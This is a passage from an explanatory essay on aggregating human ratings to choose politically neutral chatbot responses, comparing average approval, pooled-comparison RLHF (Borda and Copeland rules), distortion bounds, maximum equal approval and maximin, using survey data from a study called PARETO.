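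This approach requires each rater to judge several candidates for the same prompt, which no rater did in PARETO. It also doesn't produce an approval score for each group, so maximin and maximum equal approval, which compare those scores, can't be used. Even 20 raters can form more than a million coalitions, so a practical rule needs a way to avoid checking them one by one.

One compromise is to build temporary groups from people's rankings. To measure how divisive a proposal is, an analyst can split people by whether they rank it above another proposal, compare how highly each group ranks it, and repeat this for every other proposal. *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences* (Endriss, 2026) shows that no measure of divisiveness can satisfy certain combinations of seemingly mild requirements. So even with complete rankings, there may be no single correct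 way to identify divisive proposals.

### Which positions count as a side

Someone has to decide how many positions to recognise, unless the rule works with coalitions. Suppose response P scores 0.65 with both supporters and opponents of a policy but 0.30 with people who hold a third view, while Q scores 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50. Maximin picks P if the third view isn't recognised and Q if it is, however few people hold it. PARETO participants, for example, could only support or oppose shifting some of the police budget to social services. Someone who wanted to abolish the police would probably have joined the supporters, despite having little in common with people who wanted a modest cut.

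Stray and colleagues accept that a response can't include every position. Wikipedia's editors face the same problem and leave out views they consider "fringe", judging mainly by how prominent a view is in reliable published sources. They can argue about this article by article, but a chatbot has to respond to whatever people ask, including questions for which no editor has ever decided which views are fringe.

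Stray and colleagues suggest identifying sides by counting people, using proportionally representative clustering. This method takes the opinions of $n$ people and a measure of the distance between any two opinions, then chooses $k$ centres, each representing a side. Any group of at least $n/k$ people with similar opinions is entitled to a centre nearby. More exactly, if a group has at least $\ell n/k$ members and no two of them are further than $y$ apart, at least $\ell$ centres must lie within $y$ of some member. According to *Check, Please* (2026), this is the most prominent standard to come from applying proportional representation to clustering.

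Aziz and colleagues prove that a solution always exists and give a fast way to find one. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. A circle grows around each person's position until the people inside one of the circles have a combined weight of at least $n/k$. The position at the middle of that circle becomes a centre, and the people inside it lose a total weight of $n/k$. The circles keep growing until there are $k$ centres. Small groups of outliers with fringe views therefore can't get a centre of their own.

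The cutoff depends on $k$. Setting $k = 2$ works badly even for an issue with two sides, because a group then needs half the population to meet the cutoff. If people split 60 to 40, the method guarantees the smaller side nothing, and placing both centres at the majority's position would satisfy the definition. Protecting a 40% minority takes at least three centres, a 20% minority five, and a 5% minority 20.

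Several centres can represent the same view. Aziz and colleagues give an example with 10,000 people at one position, 1,000 at another and 11 centres to place. Their standard requires ten of the centres to be at or near the larger group's position. That makes sense for a committee, but a chatbot needs to state each position only once, so its developer would have to merge the duplicates. An older standard from *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2019) may suit a list of sides better. With $n$ people and $k$ centres, it requires only that no group of $n/k$ people would all be closer to the same unchosen centre than to their nearest chosen one. One centre per position is enough to meet this standard in the example, but sometimes no set of centres meets it.

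Counting people and consulting published sources can give opposite results. A view that 30% of the public holds would count as a side when $k$ is 4 or more, even if hardly any reliable source supports it. A strong argument that only 1% of people accept would be excluded. Stray and colleagues defend counting people, arguing that a view with enough believers to cause a recognisable controversy is no longer fringe, and that groups shut out of democratic debate are likely to turn against it. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to violence.

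The method replaces arguments about particular views with a general rule. This is an improvement because a developer has to set the cutoff before knowing which views it will exclude. But the developer still chooses $k$, the questions that reveal people's opinions, how to measure the distance between those opinions, and whose opinions to count.

### Groups in other countries

That last choice matters most for a chatbot with users around the world, because a position that meets the cutoff among Americans may fall below it among all users, or the reverse.

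American political labels also fit other countries poorly. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) places people on four scales: social liberalism, economic left and right, commitment to democracy, and hostility to elites. A country's position often differs between scales, so it can be on the right by one measure and not by another. Most political disagreement between people is also within countries, so nationality is a poor substitute for asking people what they think. The data are also incomplete. Of the 132 countries with enough respondents to plot on social liberalism, only 92 also had usable results for economic left and right, the scale an American developer might try first.

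Raters can sometimes be grouped by their side in a conflict. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that included ranking statements by their lowest rate of agreement in any group. Nationality is an obvious way to divide those participants, and American ideas of left and right would be little help. But peacebuilders are unusual in both populations, so a statement that is popular with both groups of peacebuilders could still do badly with other Israelis and Palestinians.

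## Average approval

A developer who doesn't want to sort raters into groups can simply average everyone's scores. If $n$ raters score response $y$, and rater $i$ gives it $a_i(y)$, the rule picks the response with the highest

$$A(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(y)$$

Every rater counts equally here, so a side with twice as many raters has twice the influence. A second version gives every group equal weight instead. It averages the scores within each of $G$ groups, then averages the results:

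$$A_G(y) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} s_g(y)$$

Suppose 90 liberals rate a response 0.8 and 10 conservatives rate it 0.3. Its average is 0.75 over raters but 0.55 over groups. The two averages are equal when the groups are the same size. Selecting the response with the highest average of either kind always gives one on the Pareto frontier, because a response that scored higher with one group and no lower with any other would have a higher average.

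### The utilitarian case

Utilitarians judge a choice by its total benefit to everyone it affects, and averaging approval with each rater counted equally applies this idea to ratings. This method needs no group labels, so nobody has to decide how many sides an issue has. The economist John Harsanyi defended averaging with a thought experiment in which people have an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. He argued that they would choose the option with the highest average benefit. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to argue for protecting the worst off, so such reasoning alone isn't enough to justify averaging.

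Averaging also accounts for how strongly people feel. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and score a response 0.1 lower if it mentions the grant, while the other 20% score it 0.8 higher. A majority vote would leave the grant out, but average approval would include it because the mention raises the mean score by 0.08. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, which seems a greater risk in politics than in college advice.

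### How the mix of raters decides the winner

Let $p$ be the share of raters on the liberal side, and suppose each rater gives the average score for their side in the PARETO survey. Each response's average is then a linear function of $p$.

| Response | Average score | 10% liberal | 50% liberal | 77% liberal | 90% liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, conservative | $0.74 - 0.26p$ | 0.714 | 0.610 | 0.540 | 0.506 |
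| Balanced | $0.68 + 0.01p$ | 0.681 | 0.685 | 0.688 | 0.689 |
| GPT's default | $0.60 + 0.12p$ | 0.612 | 0.660 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| One-sided, liberal | $0.47 + 0.28p$ | 0.498 | 0.610 | 0.686 | 0.722 |

Each of the four texts has the highest average approval in one of the columns. The top text changes at the liberal share $p$ where one side's total gain from a switch equals the other side's total loss. Replacing the conservative text with the balanced one lowers each conservative's approval by 0.06 and raises each liberal's by 0.21. The totals are equal when $0.06(1-p) = 0.21p$, which gives $p = 0.06/0.27$, or about 22%. Going from the balanced text to GPT's default lowers each conservative's approval by 0.08 and raises each liberal's by 0.03, so the top text changes at $0.08/0.11$, or about 73%. The liberal text overtakes GPT's default at $0.13/0.16$, or about 81%.

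No other default response has the highest average approval with any mix of raters. Claude's is on the frontier of these averages, and its average is within 0.004 of the highest when 73% of raters are liberal.

The upper crossing points are imprecise because they depend on small differences between scores that Stray and colleagues report to only two decimal places. Rounding alone could put the 73% crossing anywhere from 64% to 82%, or mean that GPT's default never wins. If GPT's default were not a candidate, the balanced text would win from 22% to 78%.

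The balanced text therefore does well by this rule across a wide range of panels, although the rule doesn't reward balance itself. It wins because it loses little approval from the side that a one-sided text favors, compared with what it gains from the other side. That may not hold on every issue. On abortion, conservatives rated the balanced text about 0.20 lower than the one-sided conservative text. If liberals rated it the usual 0.21 higher, the conservative text would win until liberals made up 49% of raters.

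The mix PARETO aimed for is well inside the balanced text's range. Panels recruited less carefully might fall outside it, since conservatives are harder to find on Prolific. Even a panel that matches the public can be lopsided on an issue where 80% of the public takes one side.

### What training on pooled comparisons computes

Chatbot developers usually collect comparisons instead of scores. The reward model they fit in RLHF gives each response a single number $r(y)$, on the assumption that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability

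$$\sigma(r(y)-r(y')), \quad \text{where } \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The reward model receives the prompt and the response but no information about the rater. If liberals prefer one response and conservatives the other, the fitting procedure treats their choices as one person's inconsistent choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical" user.

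Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the resulting rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century Frenchman. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another candidate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the reward model fits the data as well as possible, the win rate it predicts for each response, averaged over opponents, equals the actual one:

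$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y'} \sigma(r(y)-r(y')) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

Here $m$ is the number of candidates and $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The left side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any reward to each response. Real reward models have to generalise across texts, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which this makes a model rank two responses in the opposite order to every rater.

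Borda count doesn't always favour compromises, despite its reputation for doing so. Suppose raters compare only the balanced text and the two one-sided ones, and always choose the one their side scored higher. The balanced text is everybody's second choice, so its average win rate is exactly one half. If $p$ is the share of liberal raters, the liberal text has an average win rate of $p$ and the conservative text $1-p$. When 51% of raters are liberal, the liberal text therefore wins, whereas average approval would pick the balanced text by a wide margin.

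If all eight responses are candidates and the panel is evenly split, Claude's default wins, though it can't win on average approval. Conservatives rank it third and liberals joint third. The balanced text ranks second with conservatives but only joint fifth with liberals. Liberals score it just 0.01 below Claude's default, a difference that could easily be chance but places it two ranks lower.

Real raters are less predictable than this, and they choose more consistently when they feel strongly, so the win rates contain some information about strength of feeling. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that comparisons rank responses by average approval if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Political responses violate this condition badly, because the two sides' scores differ by 0.01 for the balanced text and by more than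 0.25 for each one-sided text.

Some developers first reduce the raters' choices on each pair to a majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues note that training on these verdicts ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. In the PARETO example, the one-sided liberal text would win every contest if 51% of raters were liberals, whatever the other candidates were. Majority verdicts make sense if disagreement is mostly error. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) similarly argues that checking annotators' work by whether they agree suits questions with a real standard to converge on, but not ratings meant to show what a population prefers.

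Pooled comparisons also depend on which candidates raters see. Language models often produce several rewordings of one answer, and adding a near-duplicate can change the rewards of unrelated responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many similar responses among the candidates, but the developer then has to decide how to measure similarity between texts. Average approval avoids the problem as long as people would give a text the same score regardless of the other candidates.

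### How much approval the pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage with a ratio called distortion. They suppose that each user gets a benefit $u(y)$ between 0 and 1 from a response $y$ and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(y')))$. A higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit of what the method chooses.

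If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

however many users there are. At $\beta = 1$, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time, and the bound is 1.08. At $\beta = 5$ they pick it 99% of the time, and the bound is 2.5.

Their proof uses a minority with a strong preference. For $\beta = 5$, suppose 20% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Each comparison between A and another response then splits almost exactly 50-50, because the minority is nearly unanimous and the majority has only a mild preference. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish A from the other responses, even though A's average value is 0.20 and every other response's is 0.08.

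RLHF can do worse than this bound. In the simplest setting, its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and could be as high as roughly $\beta^2/4$. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the bound. It looks for a mix of responses that raters would prefer to any other mix at least half the time, without first turning the comparisons into a single reward.

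In practice, developers also limit how far RLHF can move the model from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues found that under this limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traced that result to a mismatch between the responses raters compared and those the starting model was likely to write. Without a mismatch, RLHF's distortion is at worst proportional to $\beta$, which is the best any method can do, up to a constant factor. The newer paper, which shares an author (Haghtalab) with the older one, considerably weakens the earlier case against RLHF and gives developers a reason to have raters compare the model's own recent responses.

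The PARETO averages are far from these worst cases. On an evenly split panel, the best of the eight responses has an average approval of 0.685 and the worst 0.605, so choosing the worst would lower average approval by only 12%. The loss could be larger on individual issues.

A developer who wants the highest average approval can avoid the problem by collecting scores instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on scores recovers the average, which isn't always possible with comparisons. If a developer can only get comparisons, recording how long raters take to choose may help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates average benefit from choices and response times, using a standard psychological model of how both depend on strength of preference.

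### Majorities and minorities

The usual objection to average approval is that a majority can override a minority. If 90% of raters are liberal, the one-sided liberal text scores higher than the balanced one. Per 100 raters, switching from the balanced text to the one-sided text raises approval by 0.06 for each of the 90 liberals, or 5.4 in total, and lowers it by 0.21 for each of the ten conservatives, or 2.1 in total. The rule counts the conservatives' larger individual losses, but the liberals' total gain is still greater. With response A, by contrast, the minority had more at stake in total and lost because the comparisons didn't show this. Better data would fix the problem with A but wouldn't help the ten conservatives.

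A result that is good for the population as a whole can also be bad for part of it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) tested this by choosing the language model that a sample of people preferred and measuring how well it suited various groups. For Americans as a whole, sampling 100 white people seemed to give better results than a representative sample of 100, but non-white people were worse off. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee for Nash learning covers only the population as a whole, and looks for a method that protects many overlapping groups at once.

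Reweighting is the standard way to correct for an unrepresentative panel. If 75% of raters are liberal and the target is 50%, each liberal's rating gets a weight of $0.50/0.75 = 0.67$ and each conservative's a weight of $0.50/0.25 = 2$. In the PARETO example, this changes the winner from GPT's default to the balanced text. The reweighted average is less precise, about as noisy as one from an ideal panel three quarters of the size. The developer also needs to know which group each rater belongs to. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which tests training on more representative panels, used PRISM's data partly because public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographics.

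Reweighting raters to match the population corrects for an unrepresentative sample, but a side that is small in the population still has little influence on the average. Giving that side more influence requires weighting groups equally or judging each response only by the approval of the least satisfied group.

Some people would say that a smaller side should have less influence. If the groups split 90 to 10 and have equal weight, each member of the smaller group counts nine times as much as each member of the larger one, which arguably conflicts with treating people equally. Equal group weights also let whoever defines the groups influence the result. Splitting liberals into three groups while leaving conservatives as one gives liberals 75% of the weight, enough for GPT's default to win.

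Stray and colleagues accept that weighting approval by each side's size may sometimes be preferable. They still favour treating sides equally, partly because smaller groups often have less power already, and partly because they want both sides to keep trusting the same source of information. The second reason seems stronger to the extent that neutrality is the goal. A chatbot that satisfies 90% of its users by arguing their case may have a high average score, but the other 10% have no reason to regard it as neutral. That objection matters much less for a question such as how long responses should be, where counting every rater equally is a sensible default.

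### Can different people's ratings be added?

One person's 0.75 may express the same opinion as another's 0.5. Averaging can tolerate some of these differences in how people use the scale. If everyone rates every response, a rater who marks everything 0.2 too low lowers all the averages equally and doesn't change which response wins. In PARETO, each person read only one response per issue, so a harsh rater lowers the average of only that response, but random assignment spreads this effect evenly across responses in a large enough sample.

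Differences in how much of the scale people use are more serious. Someone whose scores all fall between 0.25 and 0.75 has half the influence of someone who uses the whole range. If one side did this more than the other, it would lose influence even on an evenly split panel. In PARETO, both sides scored the text that argued their own case 0.27 above the one that argued against it, so neither gains influence by spreading its scores more widely. This doesn't prove that the two sides care equally.

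A developer could rescale each rater's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. That would remove differences in how raters use the scale, but also real differences in how strongly they feel. Someone who found all eight responses acceptable would have as much influence as someone who loved one and hated another.

Averaging also assumes that the five answers are evenly spaced. A response scores 0.75 if all raters "agree" that they approve of it, and also if half "strongly agree" and half are undecided. The two responses are equally good only if moving from undecided to "agree" is worth as much as moving from "agree" to "strongly agree", and the survey can't measure whether it is.

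### Cutting the scale to approve or disapprove

Counting approvals avoids the question of how to space the points on the rating scale. Revel and colleagues define an online comment's utilitarian score as the number of people who approve of it, and note that a platform would probably measure this by counting likes or upvotes. The count treats mild approval the same as enthusiastic approval, and indifference the same as hatred. Suppose 60% of raters agree that they approve of response P and 40% strongly disagree, while 55% strongly agree that they approve of response Q and 45% are undecided. P wins the count by 60 to 55, but its average score is 0.45 and Q's is 0.78. If undecided raters counted as approving, Q would win by 100 to 60.

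A yes-or-no question leaves raters less room to exaggerate. This matters because *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest rater can sometimes ruin the result of a method that maximises average benefit.

In PARETO, the cutoff seems to matter little for broad comparisons. Participants' ratings, averaged over all seven statements, were 0.75 or higher in 42% of readings of balanced responses, 37% for defaults and 34% for one-sided texts. A more lenient cutoff of anything above 0.25 gives the same order, as do the average scores on an evenly split panel.

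## Maximum equal approval and the maximin rule

Average approval can pick a different response when one side supplies more of the raters. Maximum equal approval (MEA) and maximin compare each side's average, so the number of raters on a side affects only how precise that average is. Applied to the average PARETO scores, both rules pick the balanced response whether liberals make up 10% or 90% of the panel. That response scores 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals.

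### From the 2025 proposal to a formula

Stray proposed MEA in February 2025. It requires that as many people as possible on each side say the response fairly includes their perspective, and that the same percentage of each side say so. Stray suggested surveying both sides and choosing the response with "the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously". Read literally, this is the maximin rule, because the level that all sides reach is the approval of the least satisfied side. The proposal therefore mixed equal approval with maximin from the start.

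*Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), a research plan, kept the requirement that people on all sides endorse a response as fair "at an equal rate". It proposed surveying people about many variants of each response, then calibrating a model to aim for the maximum equal approval (MEA) response on new topics. The 2026 survey collected ratings but did not include model training or the factual questions that were in the plan.

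The formal definition came with that survey. Stray and colleagues write $\mathcal{P}(x)$ for the Pareto frontier of responses to prompt $x$. The MEA response is the one on the frontier with the least imbalance:

$$\text{MEA}(x) = \underset{y \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(x)}{\arg\min}\; f(s_1, s_2)$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two sides' approval scores for $y$, and $f$ measures the imbalance between them. They suggest three versions of $f$:

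- the difference, $|s_1 - s_2|$
- the log ratio, $|\log(s_1/s_2)|$
- maximin, $-\min(s_1, s_2)$

The minus sign in the last measure lets us maximise the lowest score by minimising the measure. Stray and colleagues use the difference for their main results, and "MEA" refers to that version unless another measure is specified. The first two measures need the restriction to the frontier because, without it, a response that both sides scored 0.10 would have no imbalance and could be selected.

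### Why the three measures agree in theory

Suppose that the frontier is a continuous curve, and that it includes one response that side 1 likes more than side 2 does and another that side 2 likes more. All three measures then pick the same response:

1. Moving along the frontier in the direction that raises $s_1$ must lower $s_2$. Otherwise the new response would be better for side 1 and no worse for side 2, and the old one wouldn't be on the frontier.
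2. The difference $s_1 - s_2$ therefore rises all the way along. It begins below zero and ends above zero, and because the curve has no breaks, it equals zero at exactly one response. Call that response's scores $(c, c)$.
3. The difference and the log ratio are both zero at $(c, c)$ and positive everywhere else on the frontier, so both measures pick it.
4. Every other response on the frontier gives at least one side less than $c$. If it gave both sides at least $c$ and one of them more, $(c, c)$ wouldn't be on the frontier. Its lowest score is therefore below $c$, so maximin picks $(c, c)$ too.

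Stray and colleagues think continuity is a mild assumption because a writer can make many small changes to a text, each shifting approval slightly. Their other assumption, that responses favouring each side exist, is a little loose because those responses must also be on the frontier. If the only responses favouring side 2 were bad ones that both sides would give up for another response, the frontier might never reach equal approval. The three measures would still agree, because the frontier response that side 2 scores highest would rank first on all of them.

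### When there are only a few candidates

In practice a developer has a handful of responses instead of a curve, and the measures can then disagree. Here are two responses that are both on the frontier:

| Response | Side 1 | Side 2 | Difference | Log ratio | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The difference and the log ratio pick A, while maximin picks B.

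However many candidates there are, the choice is always between two of them. Among the frontier responses that side 1 likes more, all three measures rank highest the one with the highest score from side 2, and the reverse holds for the responses that side 2 likes more. If the measures select different responses, a developer can therefore generate more responses that fall between those two.

That would settle the disagreement between A and B, but B would not be chosen. Side 2's score falls from 0.62 at A to 0.61 at B, so a continuous frontier through both would reach equal approval somewhere between those scores. Maximin would then also pick the equal-approval response, even though B scores at least 0.28 higher with side 1 and at most 0.01 lower with side 2.

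A can more reasonably be called neutral. B's gap of 0.29 is larger than the average gap for either one-sided text in PARETO (0.26 and 0.28), and anyone on side 2 who saw the scores could reasonably suspect that B was written for the other side. B may still be the better response to give people, because it pleases side 1 far more and lowers side 2's approval very little. Their maximin scores differ by only 0.01, which is too small a difference to detect even in PARETO's averages over all 20 issues. Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality isn't always desirable, and this seems a clear case. It is better to call B less neutral but perhaps worth choosing anyway than to stretch the definition of neutrality to include it.

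### What the survey selected

Stray and colleagues applied all three measures to each of the 20 issues. These are the numbers of issues on which each kind of response was on the frontier and on which each measure picked it, along with its lowest score from either side, averaged over the issues:

| Response | On the frontier | Picked by difference or log ratio | Picked by maximin | Average lowest score |
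|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 17 | 12 | 12 | 0.67 |
| GPT's default | 15 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Gemini's default | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Claude's default | 13 | 2 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Llama's default | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Grok's default | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| One-sided, conservative | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| One-sided, liberal | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |

The balanced response was on the frontier for 85% of issues and was the MEA choice for 60%. The runners-up had 15% under every measure. Switching from the difference to maximin changes the totals by one issue, which moves from Gemini's default to Claude's. Stray and colleagues say the measures agree because the balanced response is close to equal approval, where they converge. The survey is a weak test of which measure is better because it contains few cases like A and B.

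The 60% could understate how often the balanced response is really the most even. With about 93 readers per side for each issue and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the ratings, two sides that liked a response equally would still show an average gap of about 0.035. Stray and colleagues report an average gap below 5% for the balanced response, so much of that gap could be noise. If the balanced response had no true gap on some issue and Claude's default had one of 0.06, Claude's default would still show the smaller gap more than a quarter of the time.

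### When one side rates everything lower

The maximin rule compares scores across sides, so it assumes that a score of 0.65 means the same thing on both. Suppose a balanced response gets 0.68 from side 1 and 0.69 from side 2, while a response tilted towards side 1 gets 0.71 from side 1 and 0.64 from side 2. The rule picks the balanced response, because its lower score is 0.68 and the tilted response's is 0.64. If side 1 distrusts AI and scores every response 0.05 lower, the balanced response's lower score falls to 0.63, and the rule picks the tilted response instead.

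| Response | Side 1 | Side 2 | Gap | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.68 |
| Tilted | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Balanced, with distrust | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Tilted, with distrust | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

Both rules switch to the tilted response, although nobody has changed their view of how the two responses compare. MEA switches once the deduction passes 0.03 and maximin once it passes 0.04. Average approval doesn't switch, because the deduction lowers every response's average equally. On a continuous frontier, both MEA and maximin would fully offset a side's distrust by picking a response that side would otherwise have scored 0.05 higher than the other side did.

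Stray and colleagues say such distrust could have unbalanced their results. But the two sides' average scores for equivalent texts differed by only 0.01, too little to change either rule's choice. This conclusion depends on GPT-5.4 having argued both sides equally well. If it wrote better conservative arguments, conservatives could be harsher raters than their scores suggest.

Adjusting for how generously each side rates in general gives results that depend heavily on which responses set the baseline. Across the five default responses, conservatives gave an average of 0.61 and liberals 0.68. Adding 0.07 to every conservative score would make the balanced response look tilted towards conservatives, with 0.75 from conservatives and 0.69 from liberals. Claude's default would score 0.71 and 0.70, and both MEA and maximin would pick it. The adjustment would treat the models' liberal lean as harsher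 rating by conservatives, and so remove the lean that the survey was meant to find.

Ratings of responses with no political content, such as recipes, would make a safer baseline. They would miss distrust specific to politics, but it isn't obvious that a developer should correct for it. A side may distrust political responses because past ones were slanted, in which case its lower scores are a legitimate complaint. But if the developer doesn't correct for general distrust, each side has a reason to mark everything down on purpose.

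### The case for equal approval

Stray and colleagues defend MEA with ideas from several traditions, which support different parts of it. John Stuart Mill wrote that people should engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". That is a good reason to include both sides' best arguments, but a text could include them and still please one side much more than the other, so Mill's argument doesn't show that both sides should approve equally.

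John Rawls argued that people should choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Someone who didn't know which side of an issue they would be on would have no reason to favour either. Rawls also held that inequalities should benefit the worst off, and Stray and colleagues point out that maximising equal approval also maximises the lowest score. Rawls's principle supports maximin better than it supports the difference measure. A follower of Rawls would pick B over A, because the worse-off side gets 0.61 instead of 0.60.

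The philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an ideal debate in which everyone takes part on an equal footing. Stray and colleagues think balancing approval achieves this. But an equal footing usually means an equal chance to make one's case. Giving each side a paragraph of the same length arguably provides that, regardless of the ratings.

The argument from mediation is more practical. Mediators stay neutral so that both parties keep trusting the process, and Stray and colleagues want AI to be neutral for the same reason. Some mediators prefer the word "multi-partial", which one whom Stray quotes explains as "I favor everyone equally". Lena Slachmuijlder, who advises the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground, argues in Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* that neutrality is a myth and that multi-partiality is a better aim for AI. On this view, engaging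 fairly with all sides doesn't imply that they are morally equivalent. Stray agrees, and bases the fairness of MEA on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views.

This seems the strongest of the arguments, but it depends on the empirical claim that equal approval produces trust on both sides. In PARETO, people who approved of a response also tended to trust the AI that wrote it. Each person saw only their own ratings, though, so the survey can't show whether knowing that the other side was equally satisfied makes anyone trust a chatbot more. Stray's research plan included a direct test, in which only some participants would read a description of the neutrality rule alongside the response. Stray and colleagues also acknowledge a counterexample from mediation, where a mediator with open ties to the conflict can sometimes be effective. People might likewise come to trust an AI that is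 candid about its leanings.

### Objections to treating the sides equally

Treating the sides equally gives each member of a smaller side extra influence. Stray and colleagues defend this by arguing that small groups often have less power. Another possible defence, based on the PARETO averages, is that the majority gives up little. Replacing the liberal text with the balanced one lowers liberals' average approval by 0.06, however many liberals there are. On abortion, replacing the conservative text with the balanced one lowers conservatives' average approval by about 0.20, so the objection to giving the smaller side extra influence is stronger there.

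The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon has argued that treating unequal parties identically keeps the inequality in place. Stray and colleagues respond that the rule gives small groups more influence, but this helps the weaker side only if it is also the smaller one. A small, powerful group would gain influence too. They also argue that an AI that openly favoured the weaker side would lose the other side's trust, and with it the shared source of information that neutrality was meant to protect.

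Their last reply is that both sides often claim to be the less powerful one. This problem is hard to solve in practice, because a developer who wanted to compensate for power would first have to decide who has it, which is the kind of political judgment that collecting ratings was meant to avoid. Stray and colleagues accept that giving one side's approval more weight may sometimes be better, and leave the question to future work. In 2025 Stray went further and wrote that symmetry can become unjust when power is very unequal.

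Another objection is that a rule that values equality can make one side worse off without helping the other, which philosophers call levelling down. Restricting the choice to the frontier prevents the pure form of this by ruling out responses like Grok's default, which are even but worse for both sides. It still allows very bad trades, such as choosing A over B, which lowers side 1's approval by 0.30 and raises side 2's by only 0.01.

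A minimum score would handle such cases better. If a developer required at least 0.60 from every side and then chose the response with the highest average over the two sides, B would beat A by 0.755 to 0.61. The balanced response would still win on the PARETO averages. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), which is about whose feedback to collect on a limited budget, considers such minimums for each group, as well as weights that give some groups priority. A developer who sets a minimum has to justify it, and on the most bitter issues every response might fall short of it.

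### More than two groups, and unequal targets

Part of the proof carries over to any number of groups. If some response on the frontier gets the same score $c$ from every group, then every other response on the frontier gets less than $c$ from at least one group, so maximin picks the response with equal scores. With three or more groups, though, such a response often won't exist, for instance because moderates might score nearly everything higher than the two committed sides do.

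Minimising the difference between groups can then give odd results. Suppose that conservatives, liberals and moderates rate response C at 0.68, 0.69 and 0.80, and response D at 0.66, 0.70 and 0.72. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 0.12 for C and 0.06 for D. A rule that minimises this gap picks D, mainly because moderates rate it lower than C. Maximin picks C, which seems right, since D's only advantage is 0.01 with liberals.

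Sampling noise biases maximin against responses that every group likes equally. PARETO has about 186 readers for each kind of response on an issue, so five equal groups would have about 37 each. If all five truly scored a response 0.68, the lowest of their measured averages would typically be about 0.62, because chance pushes at least one of them down. A response that four groups score 0.80 and the fifth scores 0.64 would have a measured minimum near 0.64, so it would beat the first response more often than not, even though its true minimum is lower. Stray suggests that three to five groups may be the practical limit.

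Stray and colleagues also mention a version in which each side's approval should be proportional to its size. Under this rule, even a modest majority can lead to a one-sided choice. If 60% of people are conservative, the conservative score should be 1.5 times the liberal one. The balanced text's ratio is 0.99 and the one-sided conservative text's is 1.54, so the rule picks the one-sided text. If distance from the target is measured by the log ratio, the rule picks that text whenever conservatives are more than about 55% of the population. Average approval doesn't pick it until they reach 78%. Group sizes vary much more than approval scores do, so proportional targets push the choice towards the most lopsided texts available. A better way to give a larger side more influence is to average everyone's ratings with equal weight.

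### Training a model for its least satisfied group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built maximin into the training of language models. Their method first finds the groups, using only a record of which responses each person preferred. It starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then refits each reward model to the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard technique for fitting a model when some of the information is missing.

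The second stage trains the chatbot. At each step, the method estimates every group's average reward, finds the group with the lowest, and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward. A different group may be lowest at the next step. The overall goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the chatbot, $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$, and the last term is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

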